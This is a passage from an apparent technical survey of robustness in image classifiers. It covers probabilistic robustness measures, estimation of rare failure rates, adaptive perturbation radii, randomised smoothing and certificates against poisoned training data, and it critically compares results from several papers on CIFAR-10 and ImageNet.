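| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Robey and colleagues object that q, unlike ρ, has no clear relation to the resulting model's robustness, and that the measure is too hard to compute efficiently during training. They make a similar objection to the soft maximum, (1/t)·log(E over δ of e^(tℓ)), which is close to the average loss when t is near zero and to the maximum loss when t is very large. Its gradients become unstable at large t for deep networks.

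A tolerance is easier to interpret, but it treats every failure rate above ρ alike. At ρ = 0.01, a picture that fails on 2% of perturbations counts the same as one that fails on all of them.

### Estimating small failure rates

The simplest estimate of a failure probability is the share of random perturbations that make the model fail. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that with n perturbations, the error of this estimate shrinks as 1/√n, whatever the dimension of the input. If the true failure rate is 1%, the typical error is about 1 percentage point with 100 perturbations and 0.1 percentage points with 10,000.

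As in randomised smoothing, the failure rate p can be small but above zero even when a sample contains no failures. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n correct answers out of n show with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

The probabilistic accuracies that Robey and colleagues report at small ρ are rough, because they test each picture with only 100 perturbed copies. Even if the model labels every copy correctly, this shows only that its failure rate on that picture is below about 3%. At ρ = 0.01, a picture passes if at most one copy gets a wrong label, so a picture with a true failure rate of 2% passes 40% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes 19% of the time.

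Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, for a single picture. Webb and colleagues reach such rates with far fewer runs by adapting multilevel splitting, a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. Suppose it keeps a tenth of the perturbations at each stage:

1. Draw N perturbations at random and compute the score gap for each.
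2. Find the gap that the worst tenth of them reach, and make it the new level. If it is above zero, use zero instead. Record the share of perturbations at or above the level.
3. Discard the others and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. If the noise is not uniform, also reject some steps towards less probable perturbations.
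5. Repeat from step 2 with the new gaps until the level reaches zero. The product of the recorded shares is the estimated failure probability.

In the threshold example, the worst tenth of the shifts lie between −1 and −0.8. The classifier fails on a tenth of those, the shifts below −0.98. The two stages therefore give a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

To estimate a failure rate of one in 100 million, the method needs about eight stages. With 1,000 perturbations and 100 small steps for each copy, it runs the network about 700,000 times. Random sampling would need an average of 100 million runs to find one failure, and many times more to estimate the rate well.

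If no failure exists, the level keeps rising without reaching zero and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a failure probability of zero. This is a statistical estimate and not a proof, because the search can miss a small region of failures if the perturbations around it have wide margins and the surviving samples gather elsewhere.

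Like an attack, multilevel splitting pushes perturbations towards failure and returns the failing inputs it finds. Unlike PGD, it also estimates how rare those inputs are, and it needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

### Training on the worst share of losses

Training a network to reduce a percentile of its losses is difficult, so Robey and colleagues instead reduce a quantity from finance called the conditional value at risk. The value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability ρ, and the conditional value at risk is the average of the worst ρ share of losses. This average is never lower than the value at risk, so reducing it also limits the percentile.

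Suppose 20 perturbations of a picture produce 18 losses of 0.1, one of 1 and one of 3. The average loss is 0.29 and the maximum is 3. At ρ = 0.1, the value at risk is 0.1, because no more than a tenth of the losses exceed 0.1. The conditional value at risk is the average of the two highest losses, which is 2.

This average equals the minimum over u of

u + (1/ρ) · (average amount by which the losses exceed u),

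where losses below u count as zero excess. The training method uses this formula to find the worst losses without sorting them. For each batch of pictures, it works as follows:

1. Give every picture its own threshold u.
2. Draw M random perturbations of each picture and compute the losses.
3. Raise u if more than a share ρ of the losses are at or above it, and lower u if fewer are. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
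4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the average amount by which the losses exceed u. Perturbations with losses below u have no influence.

At ρ = 1, the threshold falls below all the losses, so the method trains on their average. As ρ approaches zero, it trains on the highest loss in the sample. But the samples used in training are small. With M = 20 perturbations, any ρ below 0.05 covers less than one of them, so the network trains on roughly the worst of 20 random draws, which is usually much less harmful than the one PGD would find.

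Robey and colleagues compared the method with others on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. All figures in the table are percentages of test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic accuracy, ρ = 0.1 | Probabilistic accuracy, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 79.19 |
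| Averaging exponent (Rice and colleagues) | 85.07 | 3.24 | 79.50 | 74.76 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.32 |
| Conditional value at risk | 93.82 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 88.55 |

Value-at-risk training gave the best probabilistic accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy. At ρ = 0.01, its probabilistic accuracy was 5.65 points higher than that of the best adversarial training method tested, which is not in the table. But PGD fooled the network on more than 99% of pictures with perturbations within the noise radius. For most of the pictures PGD fooled, the network had classified the picture correctly under at least 99 of the 100 random perturbations.

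### Why the tolerance costs so little accuracy

Robey and colleagues also proved that a tolerance ρ above zero can almost eliminate the conflict between accuracy and robustness. They considered two classes normally distributed around opposite points, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. For any fixed ρ between 0 and 1/2, the gap between the best linear classifier's probabilistically robust error and the lowest possible clean error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. At ρ = 0, the gap does not shrink.

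In the earlier example of two bell curves with means −1 and 1, the threshold at 0 has a clean accuracy of 84.1% and a worst-case accuracy of 69.1% at a radius of 0.5. If the input is a single number, probabilistic accuracy at ρ = 0.01 is 69.5%, so the tolerance hardly helps. If the input instead has 3,072 numbers, the classes differ only in the first, and the perturbation comes from a ball of radius 0.5 in all 3,072 dimensions, probabilistic accuracy rises to 83.6%, half a point below clean accuracy.

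In many dimensions, a random perturbation moves very little in any given direction. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of random perturbations move toward the decision boundary by less than 4.2% of the perturbation radius, and all but one in a million move toward it by less than 9%.

This also means the guarantee is weak against an attacker. An input can satisfy the condition at ρ = 0.01 even if its distance from the boundary is only 4.2% of the stated radius, and an attacker can cross that distance by moving the input straight toward the boundary. In high dimensions, the loss of accuracy disappears largely because the condition requires so little distance from the boundary.

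### Which classes a learner can learn

Robey and colleagues claim that probabilistically robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, but their proof covers only some classes of classifiers. For any small number ρ₀, they construct a class that needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples to learn at ρ = 0, but only a constant number when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. If ρ₀ is one in a million, log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 20. The proof doesn't show how common such classes are.

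By contrast, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that for every ρ below 1, there is a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 on which a learner that must pick a classifier from the class can fail with any number of examples. Montasser and colleagues had proved this for worst-case robustness, and the new result extends it to uniform noise in ordinary ℓp balls.

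Montasser and colleagues' construction used a single misclassified point in a ball, which random noise would never hit. Raman and colleagues replace the points with regions. In each ball, every classifier in the class errs on the same region, which fills exactly a share ρ of the ball and so stays within the tolerance. Each classifier also errs on its own slivers in some of the balls, which raise its failure rate there to just above ρ. No two classifiers share a sliver, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. As in the earlier construction, the learner sees only some of the balls and may pick a classifier whose slivers lie in the others.

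With m balls, a sliver fills at most (1 − ρ)/2ᵐ of its ball. For m = 20, that is less than one millionth, yet it changes the loss from 0 to 1. The difficulty therefore comes from the jump in the loss at ρ, and Raman and colleagues show that using a loss that rises gradually removes the difficulty. One such loss is the failure probability divided by ρ, capped at 1. At ρ = 0.01, a picture that fails on 0.5% of perturbations has a loss of 0.5.

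With a gradual loss, a learner can pick the classifier with the lowest loss on its examples. The proof requires about d/ρ² examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. This is an upper bound, but at ρ = 0.01 it is about 10,000 times the bound for the average loss under noise.

Learning also works with a loss that jumps at the allowed failure rate if the learner's error is compared with that of the best classifier in the class under a stricter limit. Suppose the learner may fail on 2% of perturbations, but the best classifier may fail on only 1%. Then picking the classifier with the lowest training error at the 1% limit succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension.

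The strictest requirement for the comparison classifier is that it withstand every perturbation. A learner that minimises the worst-case loss on its training data is then probabilistically robust almost as often as the best classifier in the class is fully robust. This holds for any distribution of noise within the perturbation set, and the learner does not need to know that distribution. Adversarial training tries to find this minimum, but PGD is not guaranteed to reach it. The result is weak if every classifier in the class is vulnerable to some perturbation on most inputs.

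### Adversarial training and random noise

Until recently, researchers had rarely compared adversarial training with methods designed for random noise. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven image datasets, using 13 training methods and ten network architectures. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. The 0.03 and 0.1 columns show average probabilistic robustness under uniform noise of up to that amount per pixel value. The smaller amount is about 8/255, the radius used in adversarial training.

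| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Noise up to 0.03 (%) | Noise up to 0.1 (%) | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 61.65 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 82.32 | 3 |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 78.62 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 96.59 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 96.54 | 27 |
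| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 97.01 | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues introduced KL-PGD, a variant of PGD that searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, instead of the one that most increases the loss. AT-PR, another method from 2025, adapts adversarial training to random noise. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region in which every point is also adversarial. Removing large regions of failure should reduce the failure rate more than removing isolated points.

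On these scores, the three adversarially trained networks withstand random noise better than the networks trained for it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also makes networks robust to random noise, without separate training, but that training for random noise does not make them robust to adversarial attacks. They suggest that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use.

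The result for small noise fits Raman and colleagues' theorem, because noise of up to 8/255 stays within the set of perturbations used in adversarial training. Noise of up to 0.1 goes outside that set, but Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum model may explain why adversarial training still helps. With 3,072 equal weights, the worst change of up to 8/255 shifts the score about 30 times as much as uniform noise of up to 0.1 typically does. In this model, a classifier that withstands the worst change would therefore also withstand typical noise of up to 0.1.

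Value-at-risk training did worse here than in Robey and colleagues' own tests. It took twice as long as PGD training, although they had presented it as needing considerably less computation. The network it trained seemed to have some worst-case robustness, with 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based search, reduced its accuracy to zero. The PGD attack had missed the failures, as weaker attacks had with the defences that Uesato and colleagues re-tested.

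### Scores that leave out misclassified pictures

The noise columns in the PRBench table cover only the pictures that each network labels correctly before noise is added. Errors on clean pictures therefore do not lower a network's score in these columns, and may raise it if the excluded pictures are the hardest ones.

Multiplying each score by clean accuracy corrects this and gives the share of all test pictures that a network labels correctly both without noise and with one random draw of noise. The table below includes a network that was trained on Gaussian noise and has a clean accuracy of 93.32%.

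| Training | Noise up to 0.03 (%) | Noise up to 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 58.5 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 77.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 86.0 |
| Conditional value at risk | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| PGD | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.1 | 83.8 |

At 0.03, the standard network now leads the PGD-trained one by about nine points, and the network trained on uniform noise scores highest. At 0.1, the PGD-trained network is far ahead of the standard one, but the network trained on Gaussian noise scores highest. Someone who expects only random noise of up to 8/255 therefore has no reason to use adversarial training, which takes ten times as much computation and lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

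Even the reversal at 0.1 depends on the network. For ViT-Large, a much larger pretrained model, the same calculation at 0.1 gives 90.7% with standard fine-tuning, 92.7% with uniform noise and 86.3% with PGD. At 0.12, the largest noise in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, the PGD-trained version still ranks last.

Robustness also depends on the type of noise. At a nominal size of 0.1, the standard ResNet-18 scores 61.65% under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values. Under Gaussian noise of the same size, the PGD-trained network scores 79.2% and the network trained on Gaussian noise scores 77.8%, after each score is multiplied by the network's clean accuracy.

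Zhang and colleagues report a potential flaw in Robey and colleagues' evaluation code, which includes misclassified pictures when it calculates probabilistic accuracy. They argue that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is not robust in any useful sense, so they changed the calculation to leave these pictures out.

The published results suggest that the code did not count consistently wrong answers as successes. If it had, the objection would be decisive. Robey and colleagues define success as giving the correct label, and none of their probabilistic accuracies exceeds the same model's clean accuracy. Because misclassified images apparently counted as failures, the original score is more useful than the corrected one for choosing between models.

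The benchmark's measure of overfitting raises a similar question. Zhang and colleagues report that average probabilistic robustness at 0.03 is 11.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the PGD-trained network, and 4.83 points lower for the one trained on uniform noise. These gaps presumably include misclassified pictures, because a test score of 99.63% leaves room for a difference of at most 0.37 points. The larger gap for the PGD-trained network shows that adversarial training overfits more, which agrees with an extra term Zhang and colleagues derive in their bound on its generalisation error.

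The two papers' results for value-at-risk training conflict even when both count misclassified pictures as failures. At ρ = 0.01, Robey and colleagues report a probabilistic accuracy of 88.6% for their method and 79.2% for training on random noise. The PRBench figures, multiplied by clean accuracy, are 83.2% for value-at-risk training and 89.4% for random noise. The choice of test pictures cannot explain this reversal, so differences in training are the likely cause. Until someone identifies those differences, there is little reason to prefer value-at-risk training to training on random noise, which takes a twentieth of the time.

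### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to improve robustness to random noise by training on adversarial examples but giving the most extreme ones less weight. They sample from a distribution that favours images close to the original and images with a high loss, instead of searching for one worst perturbation. Each sample starts as a random image and goes through 100 steps. Each step adds a little noise, then moves the image towards the original and towards higher loss.

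Their theory rests on a lower bound for probabilistic robustness. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the model can misclassify a picture only if it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss is then at least log 2, or 0.69. The average loss under noise is therefore at least 0.69 times the failure probability, so

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise)/0.69.

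An average loss of 0.07 guarantees a probabilistic robustness of about 90%, while an average loss of 0.69 or more gives no guarantee. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir state the bound in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, one concentrated near the original picture and the other on inputs with a high loss. They describe training as pushing these distributions apart, and their proof shows that, up to constants, the quantity to minimise is the average loss under Gaussian noise.

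The exact version of the method is therefore equivalent to training on random noise. It samples high-loss images more often than Gaussian noise would, then corrects for this by multiplying each image's weight by e^(−0.42 × loss). An image with a loss of 5 gets 12% of the weight of one with a loss of 0. With enough samples per picture, the two effects cancel.

To save time, the practical version draws only one sample per image and compares weights across different images. A factor of 0.42 would then almost eliminate the hard images from training, so Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir replace it with 0.001. With this factor, an image with a loss of 5 keeps 99.5% of the weight of an image with a loss of 0. They show that a factor of zero would give unweighted adversarial training on the sampled images, and 0.001 has nearly the same effect.

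Their analysis also shows that the practical version minimises the soft maximum of the loss over Gaussian noise with t = 0.419, averaged over pictures with slightly less weight on the vulnerable ones. The method thus trains on a loss between the average and the maximum, and the lower bound still holds in a weaker form.

In the main comparison, this method had the highest probabilistic robustness on both datasets, with both networks and at all four noise sizes. The table shows the results for ResNet-18. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against the stability of predictions.

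| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Noise size 0.1 (%) | Noise size 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.62 | 48.78 | 94.33 | 77.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 54.50 | 22.48 | 89.27 | 46.90 |
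| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 53.56 | 26.74 | 89.07 | 56.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT-PR | 52.67 | 21.48 | 89.09 | 47.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 53.54 | 17.50 | 90.77 | 59.78 |

The noise scores exceed clean accuracy, so they too must leave out misclassified pictures. Multiplying them by clean accuracy barely changes the comparison, because the networks have similar clean accuracies. At noise size 0.2 on CIFAR-100, the new method gets 32.0% of all pictures right, compared with 30.1% for TRADES and 25.6% for PGD training. At 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the new method beats PGD training by less than a percentage point, and its accuracy under attack is 13 points lower.

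The evidence that the weights cause the improvement is weak. Without them, the score at noise size 0.2 on CIFAR-100 fell from 67.12% to 63.98% for a larger network but rose from 59.78% to 59.83% for ResNet-18. Weights that differ by about half a percent are unlikely to cause a three-point drop, so part of that drop may be chance variation between training runs.

The method is also slow. Each pass through the CIFAR-10 training set takes about seven minutes on one graphics card, so the full 100 passes take nearly 12 hours. The comparison omits the most obvious alternative, which is training a network on random noise. That training minimises the same quantity as the exact version of the method, and it took three seconds per pass in PRBench.

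## Choosing the robustness radius from data

A guarantee against perturbations is defined for a particular radius or noise size, and researchers usually use one conventional value for all inputs, such as a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A fixed radius can be too large where the classes lie close together and too small where they lie far apart. Several methods therefore use the data to set the radius, either for each input or for the whole training set.

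### Three points on a line

Suppose each input is a single number and the data are three points: A at 0, labeled positive; B at 1, labeled negative; and C at 11, labeled positive. At a radius of 2, an attacker can move either A or B to 0.5. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it must fail on A or on B.

Any radius below 0.5 avoids this conflict, but then the guarantee at C also covers only shifts of less than 0.5. C is 10 away from the nearest negative point, so a classifier could protect it against any shift of less than 5 without losing accuracy.

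Morris and Murray (2024) showed in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that, under some conditions on the data, the boundary of the best robust classifier approaches that of the Bayes classifier as a single radius shrinks to zero. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable label for every input, so it has the highest possible clean accuracy. A small enough radius therefore reduces clean accuracy very little, but it also gives almost no protection at A, B or C.

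### The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier

In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) define an ideal classifier that needs no fixed radius. It labels any input that can occur in the data as the Bayes classifier would, and gives any other input the label of the nearest input that can occur. For the three points above, its boundaries fall at 0.5 and 6.

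The classifier protects a region around each input x, made up of every point that is closer to x than to any possible input with a different label. This region is everything below 0.5 for A, between 0.5 and 6 for B, and above 6 for C. The regions need not be balls. For example, B withstands a shift of almost 5 to the right but only 0.5 to the left.

This protection does not reduce accuracy. For any point z in the region around x, every possible input with a different label is farther from z than x is. The possible input nearest to z therefore has the same label as x, and the classifier gives z that label too. So the classifier labels x as the Bayes classifier does and keeps that label throughout the region. If robust accuracy means the share of inputs classified correctly throughout their own regions, it equals the best possible clean accuracy.

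Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also proved that no equally accurate classifier can protect a larger region around every input, though one may do so around some inputs. For example, moving the boundary between A and B from 0.5 to 0.7 protects A more and B less.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears here partly because the definition requires less robustness where the classes meet. In the earlier example of two bell curves with means −1 and 1, every number is a possible input and the Bayes classifier switches labels at 0. The region around x = 1 reaches down to 0.5, but the region around x = 0.1 reaches down only to 0.05. For about 24% of inputs, the region extends less than 0.25 towards the boundary. Under this definition, the same classifier's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy of 84.1%, but an attacker who can shift every input by 0.5 still cuts its accuracy to 69.1%.

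### Which learning methods approach it

Nobody can build this classifier directly, because doing so would require full knowledge of the data distribution. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri asked which learning methods approach it as the number of training examples n grows. They studied nonparametric methods, which classify an input by a weighted vote of training examples.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers take a majority vote among the training examples closest to the input. Classical statistics had established when their accuracy approaches that of the Bayes classifier. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) proved that if the number of votes stays fixed as training examples accumulate, the distance an attacker must move an input to change its classification shrinks to zero wherever labels are noisy. This happens because a small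 cluster of examples with the rarer label eventually appears close to any given input there, and the attacker only has to move the input to that cluster. Accuracy suffers much less: if the Bayes classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, a single nearest neighbour can still be right about 82% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier's robustness approaches that of the Bayes classifier if the number of votes grows like √(kn·log n), where k is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training examples. For 100,000 examples in ten dimensions, that is about 3,400 votes, ignoring constants. They considered this too many for practical use, so they proposed removing training examples until differently labelled ones are far apart, then classifying by the single nearest neighbour.

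Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri showed that far fewer votes are enough to approach their own ideal classifier. The number of votes must grow faster than log n (only 11.5 for 100,000 examples) but more slowly than n. If it grows in proportion to log n, the method fails on some distributions, even though its accuracy may still approach the optimum.

This is because robustness requires the vote to be correct everywhere in a region, not just at one random input. Suppose a region contains 100,000 training examples, each with a 70% chance of a positive label. With 15 votes, the examples form about 6,700 separate groups of neighbours, and each group has a 5% chance of a negative majority. More than 300 small patches therefore get the wrong label, and an attacker needs to reach only one. With 101 votes, there are 990 groups, each with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of a negative majority, so there is probably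 no such patch.

Kernel classifiers, which give closer examples more weight, also approach the ideal if the weights fall off faster than any power of the distance and the range of the vote shrinks slowly enough. Histogram classifiers, which divide the input space into cells and take a vote in each, do not approach it, because a protected region can extend into a cell where no data ever fall and the histogram has no sensible label.

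In a small experiment on artificial data with 20% of the labels flipped, a kernel classifier with exponentially falling weights approached the best possible robust accuracy of 80%. One with polynomially falling weights had good clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell as the required regions grew. Each result is an average over only three sets of 20 test points. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri could check the regions because they had designed the distribution, but the same check can't be done on photographs because nobody knows where the regions end.

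### A radius for each training picture

Adversarial training can estimate a suitable radius for each picture from the network's behaviour. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses the margin, the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify that picture.

The effect of training at a fixed radius ε provably depends on whether ε exceeds the margin. If ε is at most the margin, lowering the worst loss within ε raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, lowering that loss raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. After training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed ℓ2 radius of 2.5, 37.8% of a sample of training images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after margin-maximising training.

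Their method handles each picture in a batch as follows:

1. If the network mislabels the picture, train on the unaltered picture.
2. Otherwise, run PGD, then lengthen or shorten the perturbation it returns until the label is just about to change.
3. If this perturbation is shorter than a chosen cap, train on the perturbed picture as well as the unaltered one. If it is longer, use only the unaltered one.

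The table shows accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images that a network classified correctly under both PGD attacks on that network and attacks computed on the other networks in the study.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 |
| PGD, radius 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 |
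| PGD, radius 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.11 | 10.00 |
| Margin-maximising, cap 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 |
| Margin-maximising, cap 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 |

Fixed-radius training at 24/255 fell to roughly chance accuracy, whereas the margin method worked with a cap of 32/255, so setting the cap much too high does little harm. But TRADES, which uses a fixed radius, had better clean accuracy than the network with the 32/255 cap and was more robust up to 12/255.

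The small advantage over PGD training at 8/255 disappeared under stronger attacks. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, one attack cut the accuracy of the network with the 32/255 cap from 47.18% to 41.74%. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), the method is no more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

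In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) aimed instead to recover clean accuracy. Their method stores a radius for each training picture and tries a slightly larger one in each pass through the data. The radius grows if PGD cannot fool the network at the larger radius, and shrinks if PGD succeeds at both the larger radius and the current one. The table compares this method with fixed-radius training, again in percent.

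| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fixed, 8/255 | 83.20 | 42.36 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adaptive | 87.26 | 41.16 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Fixed, 8/255 | 55.11 | 19.91 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adaptive | 63.90 | 17.11 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Fixed, 16/255 | 50.99 | 49.11 | 35.82 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adaptive | 62.71 | 54.63 | 22.72 |

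The ImageNet attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so those robust accuracies are higher than they would be on the usual test.

On CIFAR-10, the method gains 4.06 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.20 points under attack. If all errors are equally bad, the adaptive network gives more correct answers unless attackers alter more than 77% of the inputs. On ImageNet at 16/255, the break-even point is 47%. The adaptive CIFAR-10 network was also more accurate on inputs with everyday corruptions, at 78.82% compared with 73.73%. The method is therefore a good choice for someone who mostly expects ordinary inputs.

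This tradeoff is worse against an attacker who chooses which pictures to alter, because that attacker can pick the ones with small radii. Balaji and colleagues argue that many of these pictures are ambiguous anyway, and that no classifier could protect them because the balls around pictures of different classes overlap at 8/255. Their example is a bird whose ball contains pictures of deer. But those deer pictures are not in the training set, and Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes close enough for their balls to meet.

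The learned radii also depend on the course of training. At the start, the network guesses at random, so PGD always succeeds and the radii collapse. Balaji and colleagues therefore begin with about ten passes at a fixed radius. Without these passes, CIFAR-10 clean accuracy rises to 89.62%, but accuracy under PGD falls to 38.08%. The pictures are the same either way, so a small radius can mean that the network has not yet learned to classify a picture robustly, rather than that doing so is hard.

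Newer methods avoid searching for each radius. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* uses a fixed formula that gives larger perturbations to pictures that are already robust. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the pictures in each batch by the network's confidence and sets each picture's radius by its rank.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the radius at random during training from a list that includes zero, without measuring anything about individual pictures. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-18 had 92.08% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 80.44% at 2/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench had 83.83% clean accuracy and 46.34% at 8/255 under AutoAttack. If the attacks were similarly strong, mixing radii raised clean accuracy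 by about eight points and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by about three.

### Noise levels that vary by input

Randomised smoothing can also adapt to the input, using a large noise level σ for inputs far from other classes and a small one for inputs close to them. But the usual certificate is then valid only if σ is constant throughout the certified radius, because the proof compares the votes at x with the votes at the attacked input x + δ and assumes that both use the same noise.

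Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier answers A between −3 and 3 and B elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 1, A gets 99.7% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 2.78. If the system chooses σ = 10 at x = 0.5, A gets 24% of the votes, so the prediction changes to B after a shift of 0.5, which is inside the supposedly certified radius.

In high dimensions, even a tiny change in σ can do this. Noise on the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 28.8 at σ = 0.52, and the length varies by only about 0.4 from draw to draw. For a base classifier that is right only when the noise is shorter than 28.25, this 4% rise in σ cuts the share of correct votes on the same picture from 94% to 6%.

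One repair is to divide the input space into regions, use a single σ in each, and end every certified radius at the edge of its region. Another is to let σ vary gradually and reduce the radius to account for the change, but the last example shows how little variation this permits for images. A system could also store the σ it used for each certified input and reuse it for everything within that radius, but its answers would then depend on the order in which inputs arrive.

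Sun and colleagues certify the choice of σ as well as the label. One smoothed model selects σ, and its selection cannot change within a certified radius. A smoothed classifier then labels the input using that σ and has its own certified radius. The prediction is certified within the smaller of the two radii, but the method requires extra sampling.

### How much corrupted training data a prediction withstands

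An attacker may alter the training data instead of the input. The radius is then the share of training examples the attacker can corrupt. A learner can calculate from its data how large a share each prediction withstands.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) studies certificates that guarantee a prediction will not change if an attacker corrupts up to a given number of training examples. The prediction may still be wrong. For example, a learner that ignores its data and always predicts "negative" would have a perfect certificate.

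In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) certify that the prediction is correct, assuming that the correct labelling function belongs to a known class H and that the attacker has corrupted at most the stated share of examples. The attacker may know the test input in advance and aim the whole attack at it.

For each test input, the learner finds the classifier in H with the fewest training errors among those that label the input positive, and does the same among those that label it negative. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the first classifier makes 4 errors and the second makes 31. The learner predicts "positive" and certifies the prediction against corruption of up to 3% of the training examples. If the attacker has corrupted at most 30 examples, the correct function makes at most 30 training errors. Every classifier that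 labels the input negative makes at least 31, so the correct function must label it positive. If the two error counts are equal, the learner abstains.

No learner can guarantee more. Suppose another classifier in H differs from the correct function on the test input and on at most 6% of the training examples. An attacker with a 3% budget can relabel half of those training examples so that the data fit both functions equally well, and the learner then cannot determine which one is correct.

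The size of the protected region depends on the class H. For linear classifiers and inputs spread evenly over a ball in k dimensions, Balcan and colleagues show that, given enough data, the learner withstands a corruption level of c on at least a fraction 1 − 2πc√k of inputs. With 1% corruption and nine dimensions, this fraction is a little over 80%. In 3,072 dimensions, it is about 65% at 0.1% corruption, and the bound gives no guarantee at 1%. On inputs outside the protected region, the attacker can lower the certified level or force an abstention.

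Flexible models are a bigger problem because the learner must abstain whenever two classifiers in H fit the training data perfectly but disagree on the test input. For a class as flexible as large neural networks, that could be almost every input. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) points out this problem and proposes a regularised definition that still permits useful guarantees in such cases. It also notes that the original method in effect retrains the classifier for each test input, which is rarely practical.

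### A radius around the whole data distribution

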